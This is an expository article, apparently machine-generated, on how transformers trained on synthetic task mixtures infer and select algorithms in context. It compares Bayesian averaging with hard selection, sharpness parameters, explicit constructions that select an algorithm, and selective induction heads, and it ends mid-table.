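# In-context algorithm selection in transformers trained on synthetic task mixtures

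## Synthetic task mixtures and learning from the prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to adapt its predictions to examples in the prompt without changing its weights. In a standard example from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), a large language model continues the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog", although nothing in the prompt mentions translation. In-context algorithm selection is the narrower ability of a single network, trained on several kinds of problem, to infer from the examples which kind it has been given and use a procedure that suits that kind. Researchers study this mostly in small transformers trained on artificial data. Because they write the data generator themselves, they can often calculate the ideal answer and compare the network's answer with it.

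A prompt in such an experiment might look like this, with two numbers as each input and one number as each output:

(1, 0) → 2,  (0, 1) → −1,  (3, 1) → ?

If the output is a weighted sum of the two inputs, the first example gives a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, and the answer is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. But if the outputs contain random noise, 2 and −1 are only rough estimates of the weights, and the best guess is smaller than 5. If every output in the prompt had been 0 or 1, a classification rule would have been a better choice than a weighted sum.

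### The transformer in brief

A transformer turns each token of its input (a symbol, or here a number or a list of numbers) into a vector and revises these vectors layer by layer. Each layer consists of attention followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector at each position with the "key" vectors of the positions it can read from, then takes a weighted sum of their "value" vectors, with most weight on the best matches. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a prediction, which is either a probability for each possible next symbol or, in regression, a single number.

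In the usual design, each position in the sequence can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A single pass through the network therefore produces a prediction after zero examples, after one, after two and so on, so an experimenter can track how the predictions change as examples accumulate.

### Drawing a family, a task and a sequence

A task mixture is a training distribution with a hidden label. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, set out the procedure for regression:

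1. Draw a task family, such as the linear functions, with a fixed probability for each family.
2. Draw one task from that family, such as one particular set of weights.
3. Draw random inputs, and compute each output from the task plus some noise.
4. String the pairs together, and train the network to predict each output from everything before it.

The network never receives the family or the task as input, and the next sequence starts again from step 1. When every sequence gets a newly drawn task, the network's weights cannot store the answer to the next one. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that training can then teach only what the sequences share, namely the families and how probable their members are. Other experiments instead draw the task in step 2 from a fixed list, and the number of distinct tasks on that list is called the task diversity.

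Four settings recur in this literature, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two of them. In the first, each linear regression has noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The second mixes regression sequences, which have real-valued outputs, with classification sequences, which have outputs of 0 or 1.

The third setting uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each task is a transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving between states. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) train transformers on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 chains, usually with ten states each.

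The fourth mixture consists of permutation rules. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) draw either a rotation of 16 symbols, which shifts every symbol by the same amount and wraps around at the end, or an arbitrary one-to-one rule on the same symbols. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ one-to-one rules.

### The base algorithms

Each family has a procedure that suits it. For linear regression without noise this is least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. (With fewer examples than weights, many choices fit perfectly, and the usual convention takes the one with the smallest norm.)

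Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. If the rows of a matrix X hold the inputs and the vector y holds the outputs, the ridge estimate is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the best setting when the true weights come from a standard normal distribution: λ should equal the variance of the noise. This is why two noise levels count as two families. Noise of 0.1 calls for λ = 0.01 and noise of 0.5 for λ = 0.25, a penalty 25 times as strong. On the prompt above, the first gives an answer of about 4.95 and the second an answer of 4.0. The examples are the same, and the right answer depends on which family produced them.

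Logistic regression predicts labels that are 0 or 1. It also forms a weighted sum of the inputs, but passes the sum s through 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to get a probability that the label is 1. It picks the weights that make the labels in the prompt most probable.

For Markov chains, the procedure for predicting what follows state i is to count how often each state has followed i so far, add one to every count, and divide by the new total. If there are ten states and four of i's six successors so far were state j, the estimated probability of j is (4 + 1)/(6 + 10), or about 0.31. The added ones correspond to a prior in which all transition probabilities are equally plausible, and they keep the estimate away from zero when data are scarce. A two-layer transformer can carry out this count. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a circuit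 in which the first attention layer copies the previous state into each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them.

The rotation procedure is even simpler, since it only has to find the shift from one example and apply it to the query. For an arbitrary one-to-one rule, the examples only rule out the outputs already used, so the best prediction assigns equal probability to the rest.

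### Bayes' rule for an unknown task

Bayes' rule turns a prompt into a probability for each candidate task:

P(task | prompt) = P(prompt | task) × P(task) / P(prompt).

The same rule applies to families. The probability of the prompt under a family is the average of its probability under the family's members, weighted by how often the generator draws each one.

In the permutation setting, suppose rotations and arbitrary rules are equally likely at the start, and the first example sends symbol 3 to symbol 8. Exactly one of the 16 rotations does this, so the example has probability 1/16 under the rotations. It also has probability 1/16 under the arbitrary rules, since 3 could have gone to any symbol, so it provides no evidence about the family. If the second example sends 10 to 15, again a shift of five, a rotation that fits the first example must produce it, whereas an arbitrary rule does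 so with probability 1/15. The odds are now 15 to 1 in favor of a rotation, a probability of 94%. A third matching example multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability to 99.5%. Any example that breaks the pattern reduces it to zero.

The smaller family is favored here because it spreads its probability over fewer rules. This requires no separate preference for simplicity. Wakayama and Suzuki prove, under the assumptions of their regression model, that uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Ambiguous prompts, those that leave real probability on more than one task or family, are therefore mostly short, so tests of how a network handles ambiguity have few examples per prompt to work with.

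### Why training favours the Bayesian prediction

The training code only penalizes bad predictions, and the connection to Bayes' rule comes from the data. Among all the training sequences that begin with a given prompt, the share from each family equals that family's posterior probability in the long run. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. The frequencies of the next symbol across these sequences are then the Bayesian predictive distribution, which is the average of the tasks' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities.

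Standard next-token training rewards a network for matching those frequencies. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. For a fixed prompt, the expected loss is the entropy of the true next-symbol distribution, which the network cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far the network's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when the two agree. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof of this for networks trained on randomly generated datasets.

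Similarly, the output that minimizes expected squared error, the usual loss for regression, is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. If the two noise levels were equally probable given the prompt above, the ideal output would be about 4.48, midway between the two ridge answers. Neither base algorithm would give that number by itself. Wakayama and Suzuki split a network's total error into its distance from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty about the task that no predictor could remove.

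All of this describes a network that reaches the lowest possible loss. According to *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026), this requires unlimited data, a sufficiently expressive network and perfect optimisation. These conditions fail in practice, so the trained network only approximates the ideal. The argument also constrains only outputs, so two networks with quite different internal procedures can have the same loss. Finally, it does not determine how a network responds to prompts that could never occur in training.

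Still, the approximation can be very good. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. When they tested both on coins of the first kind, the first transformer's loss was lower by 2.293 bits over 256 predictions. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so training on only two biases helped the transformer almost exactly as much as the narrower prior helped the Bayesian predictor.

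They also trained on an equal mixture of three families of 64-symbol Markov chains. After four tokens, two four-layer networks came within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the Bayesian predictor that averages over the families. These gaps are averages over many sequences, so errors on unusual prompts could be larger. Network size also mattered on a harder source, in which each symbol represented a pair of independent chains through a hidden code that changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks still lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits per prediction relative to a predictor that knew the source, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040.

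### Memorising and generalising predictors

A Bayesian prediction depends on a prior, and there are two natural priors for a model trained on a fixed list of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) defines a predictor for each. The memorising predictor uses a prior that covers only the tasks on the list, while the generalising predictor uses the full distribution from which the experimenter drew them.

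For linear regression, Raventós and colleagues write out both the memorising and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor averages the training weight vectors, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's total squared error on the prompt and σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ². For Markov chains, the memorising predictor averages the stored transition matrices, weighting each by how well it fits the sequence, and the generalising predictor counts transitions in the prompt.

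The memorising predictor has the advantage on a familiar task, because recognising one chain from a short list takes less data than estimating a transition matrix. It can fail badly on a new task. In regression, its estimate is always a weighted average of stored vectors, so no amount of evidence in the prompt can move it outside the range those vectors cover.

Both predictors are Bayesian and average over tasks, but they differ in which tasks their priors include. This difference is separate from whether a network averages over tasks or selects one. Park and colleagues define the memorising approach as a weighted average, although they call it "retrieval", which suggests picking out a single item.

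With a finite list of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest training loss. But Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough regression tasks behaved like the generalising predictor, even though this gave a higher training loss. The predictor that minimises the loss is therefore a reference point for trained networks, but their behaviour still has to be measured.

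### Origins

The Bayesian account of in-context learning in language models goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They modelled each training document as the output of a hidden Markov model (a Markov chain observed only through the symbols it emits) whose parameters are set by a hidden "concept". They proved that if the language model fits its training distribution exactly and the concepts are distinct enough, its predictions become optimal as the number of examples in the prompt grows. The posterior concentrates on the right concept, so averaging over concepts in effect selects one.

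The experimental format comes from Garg and colleagues, who trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, with new random weights for each prompt. Given 20 examples, least squares solves this problem exactly. The transformer's normalised error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have achieved this by memorising weights, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of around 0.2. Garg and colleagues used the same method to train separate transformers on sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

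In 2023 two groups trained transformers on mixtures of several task families. Bai and colleagues introduced the term "in-context algorithm selection" and constructed transformers that pick a suitable base algorithm for each prompt. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal rejected that description in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023). They argued that a network does not need to recognise the task before solving it, because a Bayesian prediction does both at once. In their clearest case, they mixed two families of linear functions, one with a first weight of 3 and the other with a first weight of −3. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian average at every prompt length. The two accounts predict the same outputs once a prompt contains enough examples, so short prompts are needed to tell them apart.

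## How averaging over tasks differs from choosing one

Number the candidate tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let f_k be the best prediction for a predictor that knows task k is active. Bayesian model averaging weights these predictions by the posterior:

f_avg = Σ_k P(k | prompt) · f_k

Hard selection takes the most probable task and ignores the rest:

f_sel = f_k*, where k* is the k with the largest P(k | prompt)

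The same formulas apply to families, and f_k can be a number or a probability distribution over the next symbol. For instance, *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) applies the averaging formula to Markov chains of unknown order (the number of past states the next one depends on). Counts in the prompt give a separate prediction for each order, and the ideal output is a weighted mixture of these predictions.

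With the permutation rules, after two examples that fit a rotation, the posterior probability of that rotation is 15/16. The rotation puts all its probability on one symbol, and the arbitrary rules spread theirs evenly over the 14 unused symbols. By the formula that Dalal and colleagues derive, averaging gives the rotation's symbol a probability of 15/16 + (1/16)(1/14), or 0.942, and each of the other 13 a probability of 0.0045. Hard selection gives the rotation's symbol a probability of 1 and the others 0. Both methods rank the same symbol first, so they can be distinguished by entropy, which is 0.53 bits under averaging and zero under selection, but not by the accuracy of the top answer.

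### An example with two slopes

Let y = wx + noise, where the slope w is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is normal with variance 1. The prompt contains one observation, y = 0.5 at x = 1. This is 0.5 away from the value on the rising line and 1.5 away from the value on the falling line, so the likelihood ratio is

exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) = e ≈ 2.7

The log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds, are therefore 1, and the posterior probability of w = +1 is 2.7/3.7, or 0.73.

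For a query at x = 1, averaging predicts 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−1) = 0.46, while selection predicts 1. The true line passes through either 1 or −1 at this point, so averaging is always wrong, but it misses by at most 1.46, compared with 2 for a mistaken selection. Measured against the true line, the expected squared error of averaging is 0.73 × (1 − 0.46)² + 0.27 × (−1 − 0.46)², or 0.79. Selection has no error with probability 0.73 and a squared error of 4 otherwise, so its expected squared error is 1.08. The difference of 0.29 equals the squared distance between the two predictions because, in the decomposition by Wakayama and Suzuki, a predictor's excess error is always its squared distance from the Bayesian average.

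Five observations at x = 1 with an average of 0.5 give log-odds of 5 and a posterior probability of 0.993. Averaging now gives 0.987, and selection still gives 1. The expected error is 0.0266 for averaging and 0.0268 for selection.

### Sharpness

A network need not do exactly one or the other. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, join the two with a single parameter, here called the sharpness β. It changes the weight on task k to

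P(k | prompt)^β / Σ_j P(j | prompt)^β

A sharpness of 1 gives Bayesian averaging, and the weights approach hard selection as β grows. Below 1, the network hedges more than the evidence warrants. With two tasks, the power simply multiplies the log-odds by β. In the two-slope example this gives:

| Sharpness | Weight on w = +1 | Prediction | Expected squared error | Prediction after five observations |
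|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 |

Sharpness acts on the task weights before the tasks' predictions are mixed, whereas a language model's sampling temperature reshapes the final distribution over symbols.

Research on human perception uses the same device. *How Haptic Size Sensations Improve Distance Perception* describes an observer who raises the posterior to a power, and notes that an infinite power leaves only the most probable answer. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, compared three strategies in more than 100 people who located sounds and visual stimuli. One was probability matching, a strategy outside the sharpness family in which the observer picks one explanation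 at random, with probabilities given by the posterior. In the two-slope example, its expected squared error would be 1.57, the highest of the three.

A transformer's forward pass is normally deterministic, but sampling a symbol from its output adds randomness. Sampling from the averaged distribution gives each symbol the same probability as drawing a task from the posterior and then sampling from that task's distribution. Single sampled answers are therefore little help in distinguishing averaging from choosing one task, so an experimenter needs the output probabilities.

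For some task distributions, sharpness has no effect on the predictions. In a single linear-regression family with normally distributed weights and noise, the posterior over weight vectors is also normal. Raising it to a power makes it narrower but leaves its centre in place, so averaging over all weight vectors and choosing the most probable one both give the ridge prediction. The two-slope example avoids this because its posterior has two separate peaks.

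### Why long prompts hide the difference

Evidence from successive examples adds up in the log-odds. In the two-slope example, each observation at x = 1 contributes 2y. If the true slope is +1, this contribution averages 2, so after n observations the odds in favour of the true slope are typically around e^(2n). The five observations above were weaker evidence than usual because their average was only 0.5. Doubling the noise variance halves each contribution. An unequal prior changes the starting log-odds. If the true slope has a prior probability of 1%, its log-odds start at −4.6, and it typically takes three observations for it to become more probable than the other slope.

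Wakayama and Suzuki's proof of exponential concentration covers much more general families, but it requires a similar condition. Each new example must, on average, provide at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong family, and misleading examples must not be too extreme. In their experiments, it took only a few examples for a transformer's error to approach that of a predictor given the true family, though it took more when the noise was stronger.

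The condition can fail when one family contains another. Second-order Markov chains include all first-order chains, so given enough data from a first-order chain, a second-order predictor learns to do almost as well as a first-order one. The odds then favour the first-order family because of the complexity penalty, which *In-Context Occam's Razor* separates from the fit to the data. This penalty normally grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so the odds grow only as a power of the length. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show that the rate of concentration also depends on the training distribution. Heavier tails, which make unusual tasks more common in training, help a model identify the task when test tasks differ from training tasks, but they hurt generalisation when training data are limited.

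Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the best predictor as one that hedges while several families fit the prompt and specialises when one becomes clear. Once one is clear, the exact sharpness hardly matters. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) studies a closely related case where the power applies only to the likelihood. When the power is above a threshold that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, the averaged prediction is indistinguishable from that of a single fitted parameter. This holds even if the statistical model is wrong, provided the posterior concentrates.

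Average loss is therefore a weak test of whether a network averages or selects. Suppose a network in the two-slope setting predicts the next noisy output after each of 40 observations, all at x = 1. The noise alone adds 1 to the expected squared error of every prediction. Averaged over the prompts that the generator produces, the error from selection exceeds the error from averaging by 0.19 after one observation but by only 0.012 after five. Over all 40 predictions, the mean squared error is about 1.02 for averaging and 1.03 for selection, and slight undertraining could easily hide a gap of that size. In addition to examining loss curves for their mixture of two linear families, Panwar and colleagues queried the network at many inputs for the same prompt and solved for the weights its answers implied. These weights were almost identical to those of the Bayesian average at every prompt length.

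Log loss can penalize selection much more heavily. After two examples that fit a rotation, a network that put all its probability on the rotation's symbol would be wrong about 6% of the time, and its loss would be infinite each time. Training therefore rules out strict selection in that task, though a sharpness of 2 or 3 would still give a finite loss.

An experimenter can also build long prompts that stay ambiguous. Ten observations at x = 1 whose outputs average 0.05 again give log-odds of 1, and observations at x = 0 give no evidence about the slope. But if every training input is x = 1, fewer than one in a thousand ten-observation prompts is that close to balanced. A network that departs from the Bayesian average on such a prompt may be choosing one task, or may just be inaccurate on a kind of prompt it rarely saw in training.

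Either selection or averaging can produce an S-shaped change in a model's answers. Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 longer and longer repeating patterns of coin flips and found that its answers switched from "random" to "non-random" along an S-shaped curve, which they took as a sign of selection. But with averaging, each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern over a fair coin. If the pattern starts with a probability of one in a thousand, its posterior probability is 6% after six matching flips and 94% after fourteen.

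### Mixed outputs and mixed computations

Sharpness describes what comes out of a network. How the network arrives at that output is a separate question, and even a perfect match to the Bayesian average does not settle it. In the two-slope example, the averaged prediction at a query x can be written in two ways:

p · x + (1 − p) · (−x)  =  x · tanh(Σ x_i y_i)

Here p is the posterior probability that w = +1, the sum runs over the examples in the prompt, and tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. A network that computed the left side would calculate a prediction and a probability for each line. A network that computed the right side would multiply each input by its output, add up the products, apply tanh to the total and multiply the result by the query, without considering the two lines separately.

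Panwar and colleagues' argument that recognition and solution are intertwined is therefore sound if it means that a network does not need a separate recognition step. But their matching outputs do not show that a trained network lacks one. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still lists how transformers select the right rule in context as an open question.

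### Three candidate architectures

The network may run every base algorithm in parallel and weight their outputs. For two slopes, it would compute x and −x, compute p, and add the weighted results. This method can produce any sharpness. Attention suits it well because it turns scores into weights by exponentiating and normalising them. If the score for task k is β times the logarithm of its posterior probability, the weights match the sharpness formula exactly. A large β makes the output nearly a hard selection, even though every algorithm still runs. The drawback is that each additional family needs its own components in the network.

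A network could instead average its representations of the tasks and decode the result. For the two slopes, it would multiply the average slope, 0.46, by the query. This gives the averaged prediction because the output is proportional to the slope, but averaging representations does not always give the same result as averaging predictions. For example, a logistic classifier's weight might be either 0 or 6, with equal posterior probability. At x = 1, the two tasks give label 1 probabilities of 0.50 and 0.998, which average to 0.75. Decoding the average weight of 3 gives 0.95, which matches neither that average nor either task's prediction.

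A more complex decoder can correct this. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) consider a hidden state that is the sum of the task vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and a vector for the current symbol. They prove that two more transformer blocks can compute the Bayesian average from this state to any desired accuracy. The first block retrieves each task's next-symbol probabilities and averages them using the posterior weights. The second approximates the logarithm of that average, and the network's final exponentiation reverses the logarithm.

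The proof assumes that the task and symbol vectors are linearly independent, so different mixing weights always produce different blends. It also assumes that every next-symbol probability stays above some positive minimum and that the hidden layer has one unit for each pair of task and symbol. The proof shows that suitable network parameters exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

Gibson and colleagues found a circuit of this general kind in two-layer transformers that had memorised a list of Markov chains. The first attention layer gives each position access to the previous state. The second pools information from the whole sequence into one vector that represents the chain. Later parts of the network combine that vector with the current state to predict the next state. The transition-counting circuit, which appears when the list of chains is longer, does not build such a vector.

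In the remaining architecture, the network sets a discrete task variable and then runs only the corresponding algorithm. If the variable has one value per slope, the output at x = 1 can only be 1 or −1, so the network cannot reproduce the average of 0.46. An extra "undecided" value, whose algorithm outputs something near zero, would bring it closer, and a variable with many such values could follow the averaging curve in small steps. A network with a discrete task variable could therefore look like it averages, and a network that runs every algorithm could look like it selects one if its attention scores are large. Researchers have to read or change the internal state to tell these cases apart.

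## Transformer constructions that select an algorithm

A construction is an explicit choice of weights for a transformer, together with a proof of what the network computes. It shows that the architecture can carry out a procedure, and how many layers and attention heads are enough. Bai and colleagues constructed two kinds of transformer that select an algorithm. One compares the algorithms' errors on held-out examples, and the other examines the labels in the prompt before choosing. Two later constructions handle sequences of symbols, where the network must infer which earlier positions determine the next symbol.

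### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The base algorithms in both of these constructions rely on gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For least squares on N examples, one step is

w ← w − (η/N) Σ_j (w · x_j − y_j) x_j

where η is the step size. An attention layer also computes a weighted sum over positions, so one layer can perform one step. Each position holds an example (x_j, y_j), the current estimate w, and a flag that separates the examples from the unlabelled input at the end. The layer then does the following:

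1. The query vector contains w, and the key vector at position j contains x_j and y_j, so their dot product can equal the error w · x_j − y_j.
2. The value vector at position j is x_j multiplied by −η.
3. The layer averages the value vectors, weighted by the errors, and the residual stream adds the result to w.

Softmax attention would not work here unmodified, because its weights are always positive and sum to one. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. One head then handles the positive errors and a second handles the negative ones. The flag excludes the unlabelled position, which has no error.

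For the earlier examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, with η = 1 and a starting guess of zero, the estimate moves to (1, −0.5), then (1.5, −0.75), then (1.75, −0.875). The predictions at (3, 1) are 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, which approach the least-squares answer of 5. Each step uses one layer, and a final layer multiplies the estimate by the new input and writes the product into the empty label slot.

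Ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error adds about 1.4κ layers, where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Logistic regression needs many more heads, roughly in proportion to 1/ε² for an error of ε, because its gradient contains an S-shaped curve that the network must approximate with many ReLU pieces.

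Bai and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the small errors in each step add up only linearly over the layers. They also construct a transformer that trains a two-layer neural network on the examples in the prompt. The network's loss is not convex, and the error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Choosing by validation error

A statistician who is unsure which method suits a dataset can set some of the data aside, fit every method to the rest, and see which one predicts the held-out part best. The first selection mechanism, which Bai and colleagues call post-ICL validation, does this inside the network:

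1. Flags in the input mark each example as training or validation data.
2. The network runs K base algorithms on the training examples. They share the same layers but use separate heads, and at the end every position holds K predictions for its input.
3. One layer averages each algorithm's loss over the validation examples.
4. An MLP adds up, for each algorithm, the amounts by which its loss exceeds the losses of the others. The total is zero only for the best algorithm or a tie.
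5. The remaining layers turn these totals into weights and output the weighted average of the K predictions.

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the output is a convex combination of the predictions. An algorithm can have a positive weight only if its validation loss is within a tolerance γ of the lowest. Suppose three algorithms have validation losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.50, and γ is 0.05. The third gets no weight, and the output lies between the predictions of the first two.

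Evaluation and selection together take three layers, regardless of the number of algorithms, K. The number of heads grows in proportion to K, and the MLP width in proportion to K². A smaller tolerance γ requires larger weights but no extra layers. For any convex loss, the output's expected loss exceeds the best algorithm's by at most γ plus a term that depends on how accurately the validation examples measure each algorithm's true loss.

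To choose among K ridge regression penalties, the whole network needs O(log(1/ε)) layers and O(K) heads. When the examples are well-conditioned for every penalty, its estimate of the weights is within ε of a convex combination of the ridge estimates whose validation losses are close to the lowest. The same mechanism can also choose between generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, that have different link functions.

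The most demanding application is linear regression with K possible noise levels. The Bayesian predictor for this problem is a mixture of K ridge regressions, and its mixing weights depend on the prompt in a complicated way. The construction never computes them. Still, when the number of examples N and the number of inputs are large, a transformer with O(log N) layers and O(K) heads has an expected loss of at most

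Bayes risk + O((log K / N)^(1/3))

The loss here is half the squared error, and the Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach. The network also approaches the best possible loss on each noise level separately.

Because of the cube root, halving the bound on the excess takes eight times as many examples, although going from 2 noise levels to 16 raises it only by a factor of 1.6. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be 0.26 for a prompt with 40 examples and two noise levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 contributes only 0.125 to the loss, so the theorem gives little information about prompts of the length that toy experiments use. The base algorithms also cannot learn from the held-out validation examples, a limitation that Bayesian averaging avoids.

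The theorem also implies that the construction's predictions converge to the Bayesian average as prompts get longer, though hard selection would converge to it too.

On short prompts, the construction's predictions can differ from the Bayesian average, and its validation rule does not correspond to any single sharpness. One case is the two-slope example with the lines x and −x as fixed predictors, every observation used for validation, and a tolerance of 0.5. After one observation of y = 0.5 at x = 1, the losses are 0.125 for x and 1.125 for −x. The rule excludes −x, so the network predicts 1 at x = 1, whereas the Bayesian average is 0.46.

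Ten observations at x = 1 that average 0.05 give the same posterior, but the losses now differ by only 0.1, so the network can blend the two lines. This is because the posterior depends on the total evidence, while the validation rule uses the average loss per example. As γ shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches hard selection of the algorithm with the lowest validation loss. This may not be the most probable algorithm, since validation loss doesn't include the prior.

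### Testing the labels before choosing

The second mechanism, pre-ICL testing, uses a summary of the prompt to select the algorithm. In the main example, the network must use logistic regression if the labels are all 0 or 1 and linear regression if they are real numbers. It gives each label a score of 1 if the label is exactly 0 or 1, and the score falls linearly to 0 at a small distance δ from either value. It then averages the scores. Labels of 0, 1, 1 and 0 give an average of 1, and labels of 2 and −1 give an average of 0.

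A single attention layer with six heads computes this average exactly. The number six is easy to understand, because the score has two triangular peaks and each peak is a sum of three ReLU terms. The peak at 0, for instance, is

[ReLU(y + δ) − 2 ReLU(y) + ReLU(y − δ)] / δ

Bai and colleagues use this test to construct a transformer with O(log(1/ε)) layers whose output is within ε of the logistic-regression prediction whenever all labels are 0 or 1. If the labels come from a distribution not concentrated around those two values, the output is within ε of the least-squares prediction with high probability.

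Almost no prompts in this problem are ambiguous, because a regression label with continuous noise is practically never exactly 0 or 1. The first label therefore identifies the family. The posterior is then 0 or 1, so any positive sharpness gives the same prediction. The mechanism looks like the discrete task variable of the previous section, but this task cannot show whether a network would commit to one family under uncertainty. A test with a less clear-cut result would be more informative. Bai and colleagues also construct a test for linear correlation, which would let a network make a prediction only when the signal is strong compared with the noise.

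### What an existence proof leaves open

Like the proof by Yan and colleagues, these results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

Bai and colleagues prove a result about the transformer with the lowest loss on n training sequences among all transformers of a given size. With high probability, its expected loss on new sequences is close to the lowest that any transformer of that size can reach, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. Since the constructed network is one of these transformers, the one with the lowest training loss cannot do much worse than the construction on new sequences. For regression with mixed noise levels, this bounds how far its expected loss is from the Bayes risk.

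But this theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss, and a network that computed the posterior directly, without holding out any examples, would also satisfy it. In experiments, the transformers that Bai and colleagues trained came close to matching the best base algorithm on each family in a mixture. The group did not look inside the networks for a validation step or a label test, and listed how the networks work internally as a question for future work.

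The architectures also differ. In the theory, every position can attend to every other, the attention uses ReLU, and the input marks which examples are for validation. The group describes how to adapt the base algorithms and the label test to the usual design, in which no position can attend to later ones. This extension leaves out the validation mechanism, which would be harder to adapt because a network that predicts after every example needs a new split into training and validation data each time.

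### Selective induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that copies a symbol from earlier in the sequence, usually the one that followed the last occurrence of the current symbol. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a case where the network must first infer where to copy from. All sequences use the same table P of transition probabilities, but the lag varies. In a sequence with lag 3, each symbol depends only on the symbol three places earlier. The generator draws each sequence's lag at random from a short list, and the network is not given the lag. The network can store P in its weights, so it only has to infer the lag.

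The construction is a "disentangled" transformer with three attention layers and no MLPs. It concatenates each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two, which makes the contents of the residual stream easy to read. Disentangled transformers can compute the same functions as ordinary attention-only transformers.

The first layer looks back from each position i to the symbols at all the candidate lags. Its attention scores are the logarithms of the transition probabilities, and the softmax turns them into shares:

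q_i(k) = P(s_{i−k} → s_i) / Σ_l P(s_{i−l} → s_i)

A lag gets a large share if the current symbol is more likely given the symbol at that distance than given the symbols at the other distances.

The second layer averages these shares over the sequence. Neighbouring positions store their shares in overlapping slots, so one head reading all of them would mix up different lags. With K consecutive lags, the construction therefore uses K heads, each reading every K-th position. A version with one head also works, but it uses only about one transition in K.

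The third layer attends to the K symbols that could determine the next one, and gives the symbol at lag k a weight of

u_k = exp(β q̄(k)) / Σ_l exp(β q̄(l))

where q̄(k) is the average share of lag k and β is a number stored in the network's weights. A final matrix looks up the row of P for each symbol and combines the rows with the same weights. The network thus computes the prediction for every lag in parallel and takes a weighted average. If β is very large, it copies only the symbol at the lag with the highest average share, and this is the selective induction head.

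These weights resemble the posterior, but they combine the evidence by averaging. The posterior probability of a lag is proportional to the product of all the transition probabilities under that lag, so a single transition that is impossible under lag 2 makes the posterior probability of lag 2 permanently zero. In the construction, the same transition only adds a zero to the average.

The division by the length of the sequence matters too. Suppose there are two symbols, the candidate lags are 1 and 2, and each symbol repeats the one at the true lag with probability 0.8. A new symbol provides evidence only when the symbols one and two places back differ. It then matches one of them, and the corresponding lag gets a share of 0.8 and a fourfold increase in its odds. Now take a sequence in which lag 1 has exactly one more such match than lag 2. The posterior probability of lag 1 is 0.80 whatever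 the length, but the construction's weight is not constant. For β = 100:

| Symbols scored | Posterior for lag 1 | Weight on lag 1 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 4.3 |
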